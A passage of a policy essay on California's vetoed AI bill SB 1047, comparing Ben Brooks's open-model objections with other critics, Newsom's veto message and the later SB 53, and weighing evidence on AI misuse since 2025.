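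Meta's retreat from open models looks much like what Brooks predicted from SB 1047, but it happened after the veto. Companies evidently had other reasons to keep their best models closed, and critics would probably have blamed the bill if it had been in force. This doesn't prove that the bill would have been harmless, since legal risk might have led Meta to close its models sooner or persuaded OpenAI not to release gpt-oss. The period since the veto is also an imperfect test of having no state regulation, because California later passed a lighter law, SB 53.

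Brooks also predicted that Americans would come to depend on a few companies selling access to their models. Chinese developers gave them another choice. Alibaba continued to publish its Qwen models, and Zhipu AI released GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model trained entirely on Huawei chips. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, an op-ed by Xu and a co-author, reports that American companies working on coding and legal software use open models every day, including Chinese ones. According to Brooks, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen by August 2025, compared with 140,000 of Llama.

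Morgan Lewis read SB 1047 as applying to any developer that offered its services in California, wherever it was based. But the state would have struggled to collect a fine from a Chinese lab with no assets there, or to stop Californians from downloading the lab's weights. If the bill had discouraged only American companies from releasing large open models, start-ups might have turned to Chinese models even sooner.

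## Other critics, supporters and Newsom's veto

Brooks published his essay late in a campaign against SB 1047 that had begun in the spring. By then, AI researchers, investors, members of Congress and OpenAI had all opposed the bill. Several of them made the same complaint about open models, though they often wanted different things from the legislature.

### Critics who shared his concern

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was the best known of the other critics. In a Fortune op-ed, Li (2024) argued that no developer can predict every use of its model, and that programmers would hesitate to build on downloaded models that someone might later delete. The shutdown duty in the passed bill did not justify that fear. Li also gave universities more attention than Brooks does, noting that students learn by studying open-weight models and that academic labs have far less data and computing power than the large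 companies.

Li also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, while Brooks thought it already covered too many kinds of harm. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, shared Li's view that the bill neglected present harms. Wiener (2024) replied to her in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the state legislature usually takes up one problem per bill, and listed nine other bills on subjects such as deepfakes, election deception and automated decisions.

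Jeremy Howard, who runs the research lab Answer.AI, objected in April to an earlier, stricter draft. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, compared a model to a web browser or a calculator, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm. He wanted the state to regulate risky uses of AI, in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, rather than model development. He also thought the bill could make AI less safe, because fewer outside experts could inspect models and find their faults.

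In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard traced the bill's problems to its failure to define "deploy" and "release". Publishing a model's weights differs from running a service for customers. Brooks's essay depends on that difference, though he doesn't explain it as plainly.

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, made the argument closest to Brooks's on vagueness. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng imagines a developer who releases a model with safeguards that seem reasonable at the time. A few years later, after opinion about AI has shifted, a prosecutor persuades a jury that the safeguards were inadequate. This is a better argument than Brooks's remark that a jury would decide, because even a careful developer cannot control how opinion changes. But Ng wrote before the August amendments, and legislators had addressed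 his complaints about perjury and the Frontier Model Division by the time Brooks published.

The letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face resembles Brooks's essay most in its aims. The three organisations supported the bill's goals and praised CalCompute, its planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. They asked for a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", a review of the duties covering derivatives, a broader definition of open source, and a rule requiring regulators to update the thresholds as models prove safe. Legislators dropped "reasonable assurance" soon afterwards but did not adopt the threshold rule. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued as the bill went to the governor, named that omission as a continuing danger to open-source AI.

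Brooks likewise asked for "targeted adjustments to a handful of provisions", in that session or the next, and wrote that California could regulate AI while preserving open innovation. He did not say which words he would change. His objections suggest he would have limited the safeguards and attribution duties to copies the developer controls, and narrowed critical harm to something like mass-casualty weapons. Those edits would have been short, but they would have removed much of the bill's protection against modified copies of open models. The separate ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model would have remained, and Brooks did not say whether he would have accepted it.

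### Investors and OpenAI

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) attacked the bill on much broader grounds in a letter to Wiener, using arguments that Brooks doesn't make. It argued that SB 1047 would unconstitutionally burden trade between states, and that California didn't need it because federal law already punishes people who create bioweapons or mount large cyberattacks. The firm also thought government should regulate technology when it reaches consumers, not while companies are still developing it.

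The firm noticed a risk for open models that Brooks missed. The draft it was reading created an advisory committee on open source, and courts might have treated the committee's guidelines as evidence of what was reasonable. The committee was meant to help open developers, but it could therefore have added to their burdens. The firm also wrongly claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, when small-scale modifiers had no duties.

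Some opponents went further than Brooks, who exaggerates how hard the bill would be to obey but does not warn of prison. The start-up incubator Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that perjury requires an intentional lie.

OpenAI (2024) came out against the bill two days before Brooks's essay appeared. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that states competing for the same scarce specialists would weaken the national effort. It would have left states to deal with subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. It mentioned open models only to say that federal authorities should balance them against closed ones. Wiener replied that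 the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

Brooks criticises provisions of the bill and uses federal restraint as a comparison to make California look extreme, but he does not say that only Congress may act. His disagreement with OpenAI became clearer in 2025, when he objected to what he called the "poor cousin theory of open source", the idea that companies may release models openly as long as they are small or well behind the best closed ones.

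### Wiener and Bengio

Wiener thought he had already made several choices that favoured open developers. In his May letter to the AI community, he wrote that he had rejected automatic liability for damage, state licences for new models, and lawsuits by members of the public. A developer whose tests found no extremely hazardous ability would be "in the clear". He considered the shutdown duty easier on open developers than on closed ones. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank's account of the debate, he also cited two concessions: the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, and the amendments limiting key requirements to models "controlled by the developer".

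These changes helped people who build on someone else's model more than the lab that released it, which still had to provide safeguards for copies it no longer controlled. In July, Wiener said the bill did nothing to stifle open source, apparently the line Brooks quotes. That was true for nearly everyone who uses open models, but too strong for a company about to release one with dangerous abilities.

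Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was franker about this. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), an op-ed that Wiener's office helped to arrange, he wrote that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He had supported open source all his life but did not think it was good in every circumstance. His example was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, in breach of its terms of use, and that nobody could withdraw. The example shows that terms of use offer little protection, though SB 1047 did not list that kind of harm.

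Brooks and Bengio agree that a developer cannot take back an open model once other people have copies. Brooks calls the spread of copies "a good thing" because more people learn to test, improve and safely deploy AI. Bengio concludes that someone must examine a powerful model before release. He wants a democratic process, rather than the most reckless company, to weigh the risks against the benefits.

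Brooks and Bengio disagree about which mistake is worse. A lab that wrongly holds back a harmless model can still publish it a year later, but it can't undo the release of a dangerous one. If the possible harm is very large, that favours Bengio's position. Brooks's best reply, in his 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, is that waiting also does lasting harm, because governments would be making the economy dependent on a few companies based on estimates that nobody has much confidence in. But low confidence in an estimate doesn't make the risk small. It is at least as good a reason to test models before release, which is most of what Bengio was asking for.

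### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with much of Wiener's argument. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public, and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He also accepted that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. This contradicts OpenAI's main argument and is consistent with Brooks's view that the state could regulate AI.

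Newsom objected mostly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He said the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and he preferred to build on evidence from the US AI Safety Institute and from state agencies that were studying threats to critical infrastructure.

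Newsom does not mention open models, shutdown or developer liability, which take up most of Brooks's essay. Both men thought size was a poor measure of risk, but Brooks expected the thresholds to catch large, benign models, while Newsom worried mainly that they would miss small, dangerous ones. A law written to meet Newsom's objection might have been worse for open developers, many of whom publish the small, specialised models that SB 1047 did not cover.

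The point about high-risk settings is closer to Howard's and Ng's arguments than to Brooks's. Rules based on use would suit open developers because they would fall on the user, such as a hospital, which knows what the model is for, rather than on the lab that published the weights. Such rules would do much less to prevent the harms SB 1047 addresses, since someone planning a biological attack will not comply with them.

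Senator Scott Wiener responded scathingly in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He summarised the veto message as saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and complained that the governor's office had not offered this input while there was time to amend the bill. He also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis. He had a fair case on the evidence for future risk, since developers themselves had named biological and cyber risks as threats to test for. Newsom's doubt that training compute and cost would keep identifying the right models was better founded.

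No evidence connects Brooks's essay with the veto. Much more prominent people were pressing Newsom to reject the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had urged him to do so and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had also opposed the bill. Among the critics who worried about open models, Li had the most visible influence. A second Fortune (2024) article, published on the day of the veto, reported that Newsom wanted a task force led by Li to propose new guardrails.

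### SB 53

Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, Zeff (2025) writes that SB 1047 would have made companies liable for potential harms. SB 53 relies on disclosure instead. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If the company also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.

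Wiener kept whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute but dropped the annual outside audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The table compares the two bills on the points that troubled Brooks.

| Brooks's objection | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on copies others hold | Reasonable care, even for copies outside the developer's control | No such duty |
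| Attribution | Reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to it | No such duty |
| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | No such duty |
| Cumulative harms | A series of cyberattacks could count | The harm must come from a single incident |
| Penalties | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for later violations, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 thus omits nearly all the requirements that Brooks said an open developer could not meet. Its cybersecurity provision concerns unreleased weights, so it does not apply to copies the public already holds. SB 53 also defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which addresses Howard's complaint and treats open release as an ordinary way to publish a model.

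Some of the uncertainty remains under the new law, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework, and someone harmed by a model can still sue for negligence. But the developer writes the framework, so an open developer can avoid promising controls that it will lose at release. The law also still selects models by training compute, which Newsom had criticised a year earlier. Its added revenue test shields small companies but doesn't address his concern that small models could be dangerous.

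### Rules Brooks could accept

Brooks does not discuss SB 53 in his main 2025 statements on regulation, which came before Newsom signed it, but he does set out what he would put in place of SB 1047. In *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI* (Frazier, Brooks and Patja, 2025), a Lawfare podcast from May, he said he was not an absolutist about open release but that restricting useful technology should be "a last resort, not a first resort".

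He wanted governments to do three things before restricting models: require transparency from developers, regulate the businesses and platforms that use AI, and find out where existing law falls short. He cited a British exercise in which the government asked 12 or 13 regulators whether they had the powers and resources to handle AI risks in their own fields, and all but one said yes. He also wanted public money for defences designed on the assumption that capable models will be openly available.

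Monitoring matters most in this scheme. Brooks argued that a government without its own experts reacts to one surprise after another, citing the drastic bills that followed the releases of Llama and DeepSeek's R1. He therefore defended the US AI Safety Institute when its future was in doubt. He placed the reporting rules in President Biden's order at "the less problematic end of the spectrum". At the other end he put licensing, export controls on model weights, and state liability laws that demand more visibility and control than an open developer can have.

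Brooks's August proposal, which he kept as a fallback, went further by calling for outside evaluations before release. He saw few good public-interest objections to this and criticised large companies for resisting similar rules. He would therefore accept a stricter rule than SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. His proposal would also provide the early scrutiny that Bengio wanted. The two would still disagree about a model that failed its evaluation, because Brooks would have the developer explain its decision, while SB 1047 could have forbidden the release.

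### Evidence on misuse since 2025

Whether disclosure goes far enough depends on how much models help attackers. In the August essay, Brooks wrote that even the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages", and that defences elsewhere still worked. Banks can block payments, security firms can fix software, and suppliers can control weapon ingredients. Yet he also wrote that OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions on their closed models "measurably lower risk across several categories". If models gave attackers almost no help, those restrictions would have little risk to lower.

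Later evidence on cyberattacks counts against his view. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic could close the group's accounts, but a developer cannot cut off access to a model that has been downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminals and state-linked attackers were actively using general-purpose AI. It also noted that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

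Brooks had cited the previous edition of that report for its uncertainty, and the 2026 edition still left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. Worrying test results are also not evidence of actual attacks. His narrower conclusion, that there was little evidence of open models materially raising catastrophic risk, has held up better than the word "negligible". But Epoch AI found that open models lagged only briefly behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, so by mid-2026 attackers could probably have done with an open model what that group did with Claude in 2025, and no company would have been able to notice them or cut off their access. That strengthens the case for evaluations before release, which Brooks regards as a fallback.
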